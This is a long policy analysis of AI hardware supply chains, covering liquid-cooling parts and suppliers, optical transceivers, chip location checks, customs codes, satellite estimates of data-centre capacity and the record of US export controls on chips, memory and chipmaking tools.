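In July 2024, Lee and Strom reported in *Tight supply of UQDs becomes bottleneck for AI server liquid cooling* that couplings might become the main limit on liquid-cooled AI servers. The American server maker Supermicro soon confirmed that a shortage of new components had pushed about $800 million of shipments from June into July. Tom's Hardware's *Shortage of quick couplings for liquid cooling costs Supermicro $800 million* identifies the components as couplings and reports that their price rose from $40 to $60 each. A rack contains hundreds of couplings, and for 300 of them the increase would come to $6,000. That is trivial for a rack that sells for millions, but the rack could not ship without them.

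Seven companies controlled the market at the time, two of them Chinese. According to Tom's Hardware, sanctions aimed at China limited what the Chinese makers could supply, which made the shortage worse for an American company.

Taiwanese manufacturers Global Tek, Lotes and AVC's subsidiary Fositek were already developing or testing couplings that summer. In late 2024 TrendForce still listed CPC, Parker Hannifin, Danfoss and Stäubli as the main suppliers for Nvidia's GB200 racks, but expected Lotes and Fositek to join them by mid-2025. During 2025 Fositek began shipping couplings for the next rack, the GB300, and TrendForce expected Fositek's share of orders for Amazon's own AI systems to rival Danfoss's. Supermicro's delay lasted weeks, and Fositek became a substantial supplier in about a year.

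Common designs made it easier for new suppliers to enter the coupling market. Danfoss builds one of its coupling ranges to a shared specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs, and advertises another as fully interchangeable with rival products. But customers still insist on testing. Danfoss sells a version that Nvidia has qualified for the GB200, and a newcomer without that approval may get no orders even if its coupling works. Nvidia's approval matters only to companies building Nvidia's racks, so Huawei can approve whichever coupling it likes.

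Coolant distribution units may now be the scarcer part. Supply Chain Connect's *The 2026 Supply Chain Supercycle*, written by an employee of an electronics distributor, describes production as constrained at every major vendor. Distributors profit when customers worry about supply, but the article also cites Dell'Oro on record order backlogs in July 2026. As with glass cloth, a shortage alone does not show that the equipment is hard to copy.

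### New suppliers, especially in China

Recent entrants suggest that cold plates, distribution units and couplings do not all have the very high technical barriers that Zhou describes. *Cooling parts maker Global PMX wins AI server liquid-cooling supply* (Shu, 2026) describes a Taiwanese company that makes precision parts for cars and chip equipment and now also ships cooling components for AI servers. In June, many manufacturers exhibited every part of the loop at Computex, Taiwan's main computer trade show. DIGITIMES's *展會觀察：COMPUTEX 2026 AI解熱需求持續爆發 液冷供應鏈進入規格整合* (2026) concludes that the business is no longer dominated by a few companies. Leaks and uneven flow can ruin expensive servers, as Zhou says, but a careful manufacturer can learn to prevent both much faster than it could learn to make build-up film.

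China has its own suppliers of complete liquid-cooling systems. Shenling, which also makes air conditioning for power grids and factories, began working on liquid cooling in 2011. It now sells cold plates, couplings, distribution units, pipework and outdoor coolers, according to an August 2026 filing by its accountants. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI build-out forces a rapid shift to liquid cooling* reports that dozens of Chinese companies are expanding in liquid cooling. In August, China was also writing its first national liquid-cooling standard (Li, 2026, *China writes its first national liquid-cooling standard as AI racks approach 1MW*). If the standard sets common dimensions, Chinese parts will be easier to interchange.

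Envicool is the best-known Chinese supplier. Wallstreetcn's *Envicool 2025 Revenue Grows 32%, Net Profit Rises 15%* (2026) reports that Nvidia has included Envicool's products in the MGX programme for server designs, and that Envicool has developed distribution units for Google. China still accounted for 85 per cent of its sales in the first half of 2026, according to 张's *市值550亿元液冷龙头英维克，三季报出炉* (2026).

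Envicool's accounts suggest that China is not short of cooling equipment, since a shortage would probably bring the country's leading supplier higher profits. Its gross margin was 48 per cent on foreign sales and 25 per cent overall, which implies about 21 per cent at home. The company blames fierce domestic competition for some of the pressure on its margins. In the third quarter its revenue rose 33 per cent while its profit barely changed. These figures include cooling for batteries and other equipment, so they are an imperfect guide to cooling for AI servers.

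An American embargo would mostly transfer Vertiv's Chinese sales to Envicool, Shenling and their rivals. China has little leverage over American data centres in return. Envicool's foreign sales were 444 million yuan (roughly $60 million) in the first half of 2026, so American data centres could replace its equipment without much trouble. China could do more damage by closing the mainland factories of Taiwanese companies, though the three large Taiwanese cold-plate makers have already expanded in South-East Asia.

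### Doing without dense liquid cooling

A builder who could not get any of this equipment could spread the accelerators out and cool them with air. The table compares two ways of housing computers that draw 10 megawatts.

| | Liquid-cooled, 120 kW a rack | Air-cooled, 30 kW a rack |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 83 | 333 |
| Floor area, at 3 square metres a rack | 250 m² | 1,000 m² |
| Extra electricity for cooling | About 1.5 MW | 3–5 MW |
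| Racks for 72 accelerators | 1 | 4 |
| Longest cable between those accelerators | About 2 m | About 6 m |

The floor area includes aisles but excludes the cooling plant. The electricity figures come from estimates that Zhou attributes to the manager of a computing centre in Guiyang, who put the cooling overhead at 0.3 to 0.5 kilowatt-hours for each kilowatt-hour of computing with air, and 0.15 with immersion. Cold plates may do slightly better or worse than immersion. The manager had just opened an immersion system, so the estimates may overstate the advantage of liquid cooling. If they are accurate, an air-cooled site would use 13 to 30 per cent more electricity in total than one using immersion. This would be a real expense, but it would not stop a government-backed builder in a country with power to spare.

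The longer cables are a bigger problem. At current speeds copper cannot reliably carry signals across four racks, so the builder must buy optical transceivers or tightly link fewer accelerators. Fibre would add little delay, because light crosses four more metres of it in about 20 billionths of a second, but a group of 72 accelerators would need 1,296 transceivers at the CloudMatrix 384's rate of 18 per accelerator. An embargo on cooling equipment would therefore increase China's need for lasers, and might be more effective alongside a laser embargo than alone.

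Huawei already accepts this arrangement. Its CloudMatrix 384 draws about four times as much power as Nvidia's rack but occupies 16 racks, an average of a little over 30 kilowatts each. That is close to the limit for air cooling, so Huawei could do without liquid by spreading the machine over just a few more racks. Other Chinese builders rely less on liquid cooling. In late 2024, TrendForce found that Chinese cloud companies other than Alibaba were still cooling their own accelerators with air. TrendForce expects 47 per cent of AI chips worldwide to go without liquid cooling in 2026.

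That share is shrinking. The *STAR Market Daily* (2026), a Chinese financial newspaper, cites a forecast that liquid will cool 37 per cent of servers in China in 2026 and more than half in 2027, up from 20 per cent in 2025. Huawei's Ascend 950 systems and ZTE's latest large systems use liquid cooling. As Chinese designers pack chips more tightly, switching back to air will cost them more, but by then Chinese cooling companies will have more experience.

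Immersion is another way to avoid cold plates and most couplings. The operator lowers whole servers into a tank of liquid that does not conduct electricity, and a pump circulates the liquid through a heat exchanger. Tanks are heavy, which makes them hard to add to an existing building, and technicians must lift servers out of the liquid to repair them. ResearchInChina's *Global and China Liquid Cooling Technology and Industrial Chain Panorama* (2026) forecasts that immersion's share of liquid cooling will grow from 6 to 24 per cent, but an estimate in the *STAR Market Daily* puts cold plates at 85 per cent or more of the Chinese market through 2028. Either way, immersion is a proven fallback for a builder with time to design a new site around it.

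### Whether dense racks are harder to divert

The best case for controlling cooling equipment concerns Nvidia racks smuggled into China. A buyer can install an air-cooled server with eight accelerators in almost any data centre, but a GB200 NVL72 rack weighs well over a tonne and needs a strong floor, a 120-kilowatt power supply and a tested coolant loop before it can run. Plumbers, electricians and the cooling supplier's engineers would see the site, and any of them might tell others about it. An owner who moved the rack after an inspection would have to repeat this work at the new site.

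The smuggling cases that the House Select Committee describes provide little evidence for or against this argument, because they involved processors and bare dies, not finished racks. Smugglers may have avoided racks because racks are awkward to move, or because smaller goods were available and suited their customers.

Smugglers could also take a rack apart. The NVL72 holds its accelerators in 18 trays of four, and each tray draws only 6 or 7 kilowatts. The recipient would also need the switches and cables to make all 72 accelerators work as one machine, but could buy the manifolds, couplings and distribution unit in China. Envicool's place in Nvidia's programme suggests that at least one Chinese company already knows the required connections well.

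The receiving building does not need a water loop either. Supermicro offers a sidecar for its eight-accelerator Rubin servers, intended for data centres without liquid cooling. The room's air conditioning must still remove the heat, which limits how many servers a small site can hold. However, a smuggler could divide a shipment among several sites.

Chinese companies can also use dense racks without importing them. TrendForce expects their overseas projects to help double shipments of Nvidia's rack-scale systems in 2026. Engineers in China can work on those machines remotely, however hard the racks would be to move. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies to the chips and places no new restriction on the cooling equipment.

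## What tracking these parts could reveal

China can make its own cooling equipment, so withholding it would achieve little. A government might still track it to learn who is building AI data centres. Investigators can trace hardware by following one unit from its maker to its user, by counting the units that reach a company or country, or by looking for equipment already in place. Transceivers are the easiest of the parts around the chip to identify individually. But the cooling plant outside a data centre is a better guide to its computing power, and analysts can measure that plant from satellite images.

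### Following a single part

When a technician plugs in a transceiver, the switch or server reads a small memory inside it. Industry standards specify what this memory holds, including the vendor's name, a part number, a serial number and a date of manufacture. Network engineers use the data for inventories, so an operator can quickly list every transceiver in a data centre. An inspector with that list could ask the manufacturers who bought each one.

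This depends on the operator's cooperation, because a transceiver communicates only with its host and can't transmit its location. The operator has to supply the list or let an inspector read the modules. A module's memory also holds whatever the manufacturer wrote there, and manufacturers often make the same module under several customers' brands.

Tracking the other parts would reveal less. Film and glass cloth are hard to trace once a factory builds them into a substrate. A laboratory could cut the substrate open and identify the type of glass, but not the roll it came from. The factory's production records might link the substrate to the roll, since manufacturers need such records to investigate defects.

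| Part | Identity it carries | After installation |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Unique number and, in recent Nvidia models, a secret key | Software can check it from a distance |
| Optical transceiver | Vendor, part number, serial number and date | The host can read it |
| Circuit board | Usually a maker's mark, date code and design number | Someone must open the server |
| Coolant distribution unit | Serial number on a plate | Anyone in the room can read it |
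| Build-up film and glass cloth | Batch number on the packaging | Only the material remains |

### Location checks for chips

With its secret key, an accelerator can sign a message in a way that no other chip can. A trusted server could send the chip a random number and time the signed reply. Light travels through about 200 kilometres of fibre in a millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

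greatest distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres from the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply through fibre. A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because congestion can also cause delays, so every chip needs a trusted server fairly nearby. Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, says the method can identify which country a chip is in.

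Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, said in 2025 that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology needed to track them. Independent experts agreed, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes a related tool that Nvidia sells, Fleet Intelligence, which was announced in December 2025. The software lets customers monitor their chips across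 data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, would require checks on advanced chips sold abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The bill does not require electronic tracking. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate (CBO, 2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible methods.

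In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post that quotes the committee's text, Rehman (2026) points out that the Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to impose the first requirements. Stronger mechanisms might take about four years. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be unannounced, and that it would allow, but not require, the department to record every exported chip's location and user. That record would matter most for monitoring, because without it each exporter might know about its own chips but no official could count the total.

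The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks could make chips easier to attack. Audits would avoid that problem, but they are slower and rely on access to the building.

The bill now has a good chance of becoming law as part of the annual defence authorisation act. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the act. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026) quotes an advocate of AI safety legislation who put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65 per cent. Congress had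 not yet published the final text.

None of these checks would cover Huawei's Ascend chips, so foreign governments would have to look for other evidence of them, such as purchases of the surrounding parts.

### What customs records can separate

The trade statistics codes that cover such purchases are too broad to reveal AI construction. They belong to the Harmonized System, a set of six-digit codes that the World Customs Organization maintains and nearly every trading country uses to classify goods.

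| Part | International code | Other goods in the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Optical transceivers | 8517.62 | Network switches, routers and Wi-Fi equipment |
| Bare circuit boards | 8534.00 | Boards for cars, phones and appliances |
| Centrifugal pumps | 8413.70 | Pumps for buildings, farms and factories |
| Heat exchangers | 8419.50 | Equipment for ships and chemical plants |
| Glass cloth | 7019 | Insulation and other glass-fibre products |

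Countries can add digits to the international customs codes to create narrower categories, but the existing subdivisions seldom separate AI parts from other goods. For example, China's category for circuit boards with more than four layers covers both a 6-layer board for a car and a 24-layer board for an AI server.

Customs statistics normally include the value of goods, which can help analysts estimate what share of the transceivers in a shipment are fast. Suppose that slow transceivers cost $20 and fast ones $500. If a shipment averaged $100 per transceiver, one-sixth of them would be fast. The calculation fails when the same customs category includes switches that cost thousands of dollars, or when a company sells to its own foreign branch at an artificial price.

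A government could create a separate national customs code for transceivers of 400 gigabits and above. This would be quicker than changing the international codes, which countries revise roughly every five years, next in 2028. It would give a fairly good count of honestly declared imports. But modules shipped from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data centre never pass through customs, so better codes would be least useful for tracking data centre builders in China, the group Washington knows least about.

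### From transceivers to accelerators

If investigators found 300,000 fast transceivers that they could not match to any known data centre, those would be enough for 60,000 to 100,000 accelerators, assuming each accelerator needs 3 to 5.

That ratio is plausible as a world average. Manufacturers shipped about 43 million fast modules in 2025 and almost 20 million in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Dividing total modules by chips gives 3.1 modules per chip. This check is crude because it leaves out modules shipped before 2025 and includes many used in ordinary networks. These errors have opposite effects on the ratio but may not cancel out.

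An individual cluster can be far from the average. Accelerators usually communicate through several layers of switches. In a network without bottlenecks, every layer has enough capacity for all the accelerators to send data at full speed, which amounts to one link per accelerator in each layer. An optical link needs a module at both ends, so:

modules per accelerator = 2 × layers of optical links

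Designers can reduce the number of optical modules by using copper between the accelerators and the nearest switches, or by using switch modules that each carry two links. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 needs many more modules because it uses optical links inside each group of accelerators.

| Network | Modules per accelerator | Accelerators implied by 300,000 modules |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of links, the first copper, the second with two links per module | 1 | 300,000 |
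| Three layers of optical links, with two links per switch module | 3.5 | 86,000 |
| Two layers of optical links, with one link per module | 4 | 75,000 |
| Three layers of optical links, with one link per module | 6 | 50,000 |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 18 | 17,000 |

A transceiver count for a single cluster is hard to interpret without knowing the cluster's size and design. The Foundation for American Innovation estimates that a GB200 cluster needs nearly 18,500 transceivers. That would serve 3,700 to 6,200 accelerators at 3 to 5 transceivers per accelerator, but about 18,500 at one per accelerator.

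Accelerators also differ in speed. An Ascend 910C has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so 17,000 of them match the performance of fewer than 6,000 Blackwells. The same 300,000 modules could connect 100,000 Blackwells at 3 modules each. An analyst who didn't know the design could therefore be wrong about the computing power by a factor of more than fifteen.

Spares and other uses lower the estimate further. If operators kept a tenth of the modules in storage and a third of the rest went to telephone companies and ordinary data centres, 180,000 would remain for AI. At 3 to 5 modules per accelerator, they would connect 36,000 to 60,000 accelerators. Counting only modules of 800 gigabits or more would exclude much of the non-AI demand, but also many Chinese clusters, which mostly use slower modules.

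Transceiver counts are more useful when investigators know the design. If all 300,000 modules were going into CloudMatrix systems, Huawei would have enough for 43 of them. Even when investigators don't know how many modules each system uses, counts can reveal a trend. A builder that doubles its purchases while keeping the same design is probably doubling its construction. Counts from before and after a switch to faster modules or co-packaged optics would not be comparable.

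### Measuring a site by its cooling

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, and the equipment that releases this heat usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes large chillers as hard to hide, and Epoch AI uses them to estimate how much power a site's computers can draw.

Its analysts first find a site through news reports, company announcements, planning documents or satellite images. To distinguish it from a factory or warehouse, they look for cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation together. They then examine a detailed image, preferably one in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, to identify the type of cooling unit and count its fans. Specifications for hundreds of products show how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor area and the number and size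 of its fans. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the next step as:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. They used a model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 211.7 megawatts of cooling.

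The same method can give a rough count of accelerators. Take a site with 210 megawatts of cooling and assume an overhead of 1.1, which leaves 191 megawatts for the computers. Each accelerator in a 120-kilowatt rack of 72 accounts for about 1.67 kilowatts. Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, which brings the total to 1.9 kilowatts:

191,000 kW / 1.9 kW ≈ 100,000 accelerators

Epoch AI finds that 80 per cent of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the site held accelerators of that type, it would therefore probably have between 70,000 and 140,000 of them, a much narrower range than the transceiver count gives. But if it held Huawei's systems, which need about 2.5 times as much energy for the same work, its computing power would be 60 per cent lower. A picture of the roof doesn't show which chips are inside, so for most sites Epoch AI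 infers the type from the owner's recent purchases. This works less well when the owner is secretive.

The model's estimates have been accurate so far. In the two cases where Epoch AI has learned a site's actual cooling capacity, they were almost exactly right. In other cases, they were between 77 and 118 per cent of a reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. But Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit this reference data, so larger errors at new sites would be unsurprising. The equipment's specifications allow the true capacity to be anywhere from half to twice the prediction.

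Analysts can also misidentify equipment. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports estimates from about 200 to 500 megawatts for xAI's Colossus site in Tennessee, which uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The published figure was 300 megawatts.

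The method misses other sites altogether. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Water-cooled chillers are often indoors. Many sites below 100 megawatts attract no publicity, and together they could contain a lot of computing power. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites are in the United States, where permits and company statements help analysts find them and check the results. Many other countries have fewer such documents available.

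Images also show little about what happens inside a finished building. The Federation of American Scientists considers them better for following construction than for monitoring operations. It also notes that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on computing power, argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. Epoch AI's results since then are a reasonable answer to the claim about power consumption, but not to the claims about the number and type of chips.

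### Checking an AI agreement

Satellite images are more reliable for checking a declaration than for finding a secret site. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. Images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel appeared to be nearing completion only in August. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that inspectors could use such images under an AI agreement, as one source of evidence among several. If a government declared a 100-megawatt site and the roof had enough cooling for 300 megawatts, inspectors would have grounds to question the declaration.

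Counting optical modules could help inspectors check how a site's chips are connected. Sastry and colleagues propose an international registry of AI chips and suggest enforcing limits on computing power by physically restricting the links between chips. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 accelerators in separate groups of 72. Copper can make the links within each group, so the site should need few optical modules except for storage and outside connections. Joining all the accelerators in one of the conventional networks described above would take 10,000 to 60,000 modules. Inspectors who found that many would have reason to doubt the declaration, even if they could not calculate exactly how many the site should need.

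Researchers have not yet fully worked out how such a system would operate. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying chip locations and mapping the supply chain as unsolved problems. Barnett and Scher also ask which computing hardware governments would need to monitor after an international halt to frontier AI development, and how they could monitor the hardware they knew about.

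False alarms would be a serious problem because ordinary data centres buy similar equipment. For example, in a country with 1,000 large data centres, 10 of them undeclared AI sites, an indicator that flagged 90 per cent of the AI sites and 5 per cent of the others would flag 9 AI sites and about 50 ordinary ones. Fewer than one in six flagged sites would be AI sites. Applying a second, equally accurate indicator to the flagged sites, such as transceiver purchases, would leave about 8 AI sites and 2 or 3 ordinary ones if the two indicators' errors were unrelated. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because a large cloud data centre could have both a large cooling plant and many transceivers.

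Supplier records would help resolve these cases, but companies have good reasons to keep them private. Orders for transceivers and cooling equipment can reveal a customer's expansion plans months before a building opens. Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring could leak commercial and strategic secrets, and they recommend excluding small-scale and non-AI computing. Suppliers could report only large orders, or send their figures to an international body that published only totals. Totals would protect customers better but would do little to help investigate a particular site.

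The most important records for monitoring China belong to Chinese companies. A foreign government can't compel Innolight, Envicool or a mainland board maker to report domestic sales, and China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Without an agreement with China, the United States would have only allied suppliers' records, which would cover less of the market as Chinese builders bought more from domestic suppliers.

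Inspecting goods after their sale is also slow. American officials have found that visits to check chipmaking tools in China can take weeks or months to arrange. Sellers may lose track of their equipment too. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese factories have upgraded older ASML machines with parts from the secondary market and engineers from other companies. A cooling supplier could lose track of its equipment if a Chinese company took over the maintenance.

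Delays would harm inspections of cooling equipment less than inspections of small parts. An operator with several weeks' notice could move boxes of transceivers to another building. Removing a row of chillers would require cranes and lorries, shut down the computers that depended on them, and probably be visible in the next satellite image.

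## The record of controls on parts of AI systems

Since 2018 the United States has restricted the memory used beside AI chips, the machines that make the chips, the American parts in Huawei's and ZTE's equipment, and the speed of the links between AI chips. Nvidia got around the limit on link speed by changing one feature of its chips. Huawei replaced most of its American suppliers, but it did not replace TSMC, the Taiwanese company that had made its most advanced chips. China still lacks extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and a large domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory.

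### Slower links between chips

The closest precedent for controlling optical interconnects is a data-transfer threshold that the US government set in October 2022 and dropped a year later. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China only if it had both a processing performance of at least 4,800, in the same units that the November 2026 rule uses, and a total data-transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second, roughly what three 800-gigabit optical modules carry. The total included traffic in both directions over every connection except those to volatile memory. The bureau judged a chip on both measures by the highest values in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

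Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. For China, Nvidia produced the A800 and H800, which calculated just as fast in the formats used for AI but had slower links to other accelerators. The A100's links ran at 600 gigabytes a second and the H100's at 900. The Congressional Research Service says Nvidia cut the links from 600 to 400, which is right for the A100 but not for the H100.

| Chip | Links to other accelerators | Processing performance | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
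|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | About 5,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | About 5,000 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 GB/s | About 15,800 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 GB/s | About 15,800 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 GB/s | About 2,400 | No | No, until 2025 |

The H800 had more than three times the processing performance that the rule was meant to stop, and Chinese companies could buy it freely for months. How much the slower links cost them depended on their software. Suppose that an H100 spends 20 per cent of its training time exchanging data over these links. On an H800 the exchange takes 2.25 times as long, so the whole job takes 25 per cent longer:

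80 + (20 × 2.25) = 125

The loss shrinks if the chips keep calculating while the data moves. DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on H800s, designed its software to do this. The slower links also ran only between accelerators in the same server. Optical modules connect to separate network cards, which the rule did not restrict, so a Chinese company could link its servers as fast as an American one.

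A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said it had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It removed the transfer-rate condition, so any chip with a performance of 4,800 or more needed a licence however slow its links were. It also added a test of performance density (performance divided by chip area) to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get the same computing power.

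Nvidia then designed the H20 to get round the second rule too, but this time it had to cut processing performance to about 15 per cent of the H100's. The H20 has fast memory and full-speed links, and is much better at running finished models than at training new ones.

The House Select Committee on the CCP says that DeepSeek also trained on restricted Nvidia chips and extracted capabilities from American models, so its success does not prove that slow links are harmless. Nobody has published a comparison that separates these advantages from the effect of the links. The bureau's reversal is stronger evidence than DeepSeek's success, because the bureau had access to intelligence reports and decided that the condition was letting through chips that mattered.

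The rule failed mainly because it covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by reducing whichever feature its customers would miss least. Requiring a licence for either fast links or fast processing would have prevented this, but it would also have covered the chips in ordinary network switches, which move a lot of data. The 2022 rule contained an either-or category starting at only 150 gigabytes a second, but that category required licences for exports to Iran, Syria and North Korea, not China. The proposed 3.2-terabit limit on Chinese transceivers has a similar weakness.

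As an experiment in monitoring, the 2023 rule also let exporters send some less powerful chips to China without a licence if they notified the bureau and waited up to 25 days for objections. But exporters had to give notice only before the first shipment under each purchase order, and the rule did not require notice of resales inside China. Officials could therefore learn who first bought the chips but not necessarily who ended up using them.

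### High-bandwidth memory

The 2022 and 2023 rules kept the best accelerators from China but let Chinese companies buy memory for accelerators of their own. Huawei's Ascend 910B used memory from Samsung, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*. On 2 December 2024 the US government banned sales of such memory to anyone in China and to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

Micron in the United States and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea dominate the market for this memory. The American rule applies to the Korean companies because they make their chips with American machines. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the countrywide ban covers memory with a bandwidth above 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of the memory package. That permits HBM2, introduced in 2016, but nothing newer. Even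 HBM2 must go directly to its final user, who may not use it for AI. The rule also restricted machines that make the vertical connections through stacked memory, to keep China from producing its own.

Chinese companies had time to stockpile memory. Rhodium Group reports that Huawei, Alibaba and others began doing so in early 2024, and the government gave suppliers another month before the ban took effect. Each Ascend 910C accelerator uses two processor dies and eight stacks of memory, so every million stacks in storage would be enough for 125,000 accelerators. Huawei obtained nearly three million dies from TSMC through Sophgo, enough for about 1.5 million accelerators if every die worked. It would have needed about 12 million stacks to use them all.

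How much the ban has reduced Huawei's output so far is unclear. The House Select Committee cites an American government estimate that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Those chips would need at most 1.6 million memory stacks, and poor yields at SMIC could explain the low estimate just as well as a memory shortage. Goujon and colleagues forecast that memory will be the tighter limit in 2027, when SMIC could supply processors for more than a million accelerators. If they are right, that would be consistent with stockpiling having delayed the ban's effect.

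The ban on memory appears to be having some effect. The Congressional Research Service noted in September 2025 that China was reportedly pressing Washington to relax it. China would have less reason to use its bargaining power this way if its companies could easily make or smuggle the memory.

China's best hope of replacing the imports is CXMT, its main maker of ordinary computer memory. In December 2024 Rhodium Group described rumours that CXMT was producing HBM2, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, in volume. But the House Select Committee found in April 2026 that CXMT had not mass-produced any high-bandwidth memory, and later that year Goujon and colleagues still considered its ability to do so unproven. CXMT may have made progress since these assessments, but replacing the imports would take more than producing HBM2, because leading accelerators already use memory several generations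 newer.

American policy has been easier on CXMT than on Huawei. CXMT was still not on the Entity List in September 2025, so it could buy American tools without a licence unless another rule required one. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a SemiAnalysis study, reports that the American toolmaker Applied Materials had earned more than $3 billion from CXMT. It also describes how CXMT escaped a control on factories making memory with features of 18 nanometres or less. A new way of measuring the features put CXMT's process just outside the limit, and the company renamed the process "19nm" without changing how it made the chips.

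A general shortage could account for some of Huawei's difficulty. All three foreign suppliers have warned that demand in 2026 exceeds what they can make, so Huawei would probably have struggled to buy enough memory even without a ban. The ban also does not always keep the memory out of China. The H20 contains HBM3, which Chinese chip designers are not allowed to buy separately, and the US government approved H20 sales again in August 2025. Chinese AI companies could then get this memory by buying finished accelerators, though that did not help Huawei.

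### Chipmaking machines and their upkeep

The Netherlands has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of all of China since 2019. Most other chipmaking tools faced narrower controls, and China spent $38 billion on foreign tools and services in 2024. In a briefing on the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) said it had restricted exports of "any U.S. tools or components" to Chinese factories capable of making advanced chips. This restriction covered a huge range of goods, but only when they were going to those factories.

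Chinese companies responded by placing factories that could import more equipment next to blacklisted ones. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. The United States had blacklisted the building that made advanced chips, but the other could import many tools because it officially made older chips. In Shenzhen, Pengjin was building a factory across the street from PXW, a blacklisted, Huawei-linked maker of advanced chips. Pengjin could buy nearly all the equipment that PXW could not.

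Toolmakers also found gaps in the controls. The American company Lam Research could not send a certain etching chamber to China from the United States, but could legally sell the same chamber from Malaysia if no Americans took part. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's network of chip companies spent $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. More than half of the equipment came from American companies.

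Some of China's spending went towards making older chips rather than evading the controls. Chinese companies were building more capacity for these chips, which go into cars and appliances, than the rest of the world combined. But customs data suggest that they were also buying better machines. Rhodium Group found that the average price of lithography machines imported into China more than tripled between early 2022 and early 2024. The average price of ASML's comparable machines worldwide rose by only about 20 per cent, so most of the increase must have come from a shift to more advanced models.

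Customs data worked well for monitoring purchases of chipmaking machines because officials record the machines in fairly narrow categories, and each one costs so much that a few purchases can move the average. The data also showed which regions were buying. Cheap parts in broad categories, such as pumps and transceivers, would be much harder to track this way.

The controls still seem to have slowed China's chipmakers. SMIC began shipping 7-nanometre chips in 2023, five years after TSMC. By itself this is weak evidence, because SMIC was already about four years behind when it started producing 14-nanometre chips in late 2019. The delay at the next step, 5 nanometres, is stronger evidence. TSMC shipped 5-nanometre chips in 2020, and in April 2026 China still could not make them at scale, so that gap had reached almost six years and was growing. TSMC also came to rely heavily on extreme ultraviolet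 machines at this step. SMIC might have needed several years to master the machines if it had received them, so the ban probably explains only part of the delay.

#### Spare parts and servicing

A chipmaking machine needs replacement parts, software updates and visits from engineers for as long as it runs. Denying these could in theory disable machines that China already has. In 2024 Patel and colleagues predicted that if the United States cut off all equipment with any American content, existing Chinese factories would be severely handicapped, and perhaps inoperable, within six months. Rhodium Group reported that servicing was a core priority for American negotiators, who expected the share of chips that worked to fall to critically low levels without foreign help.

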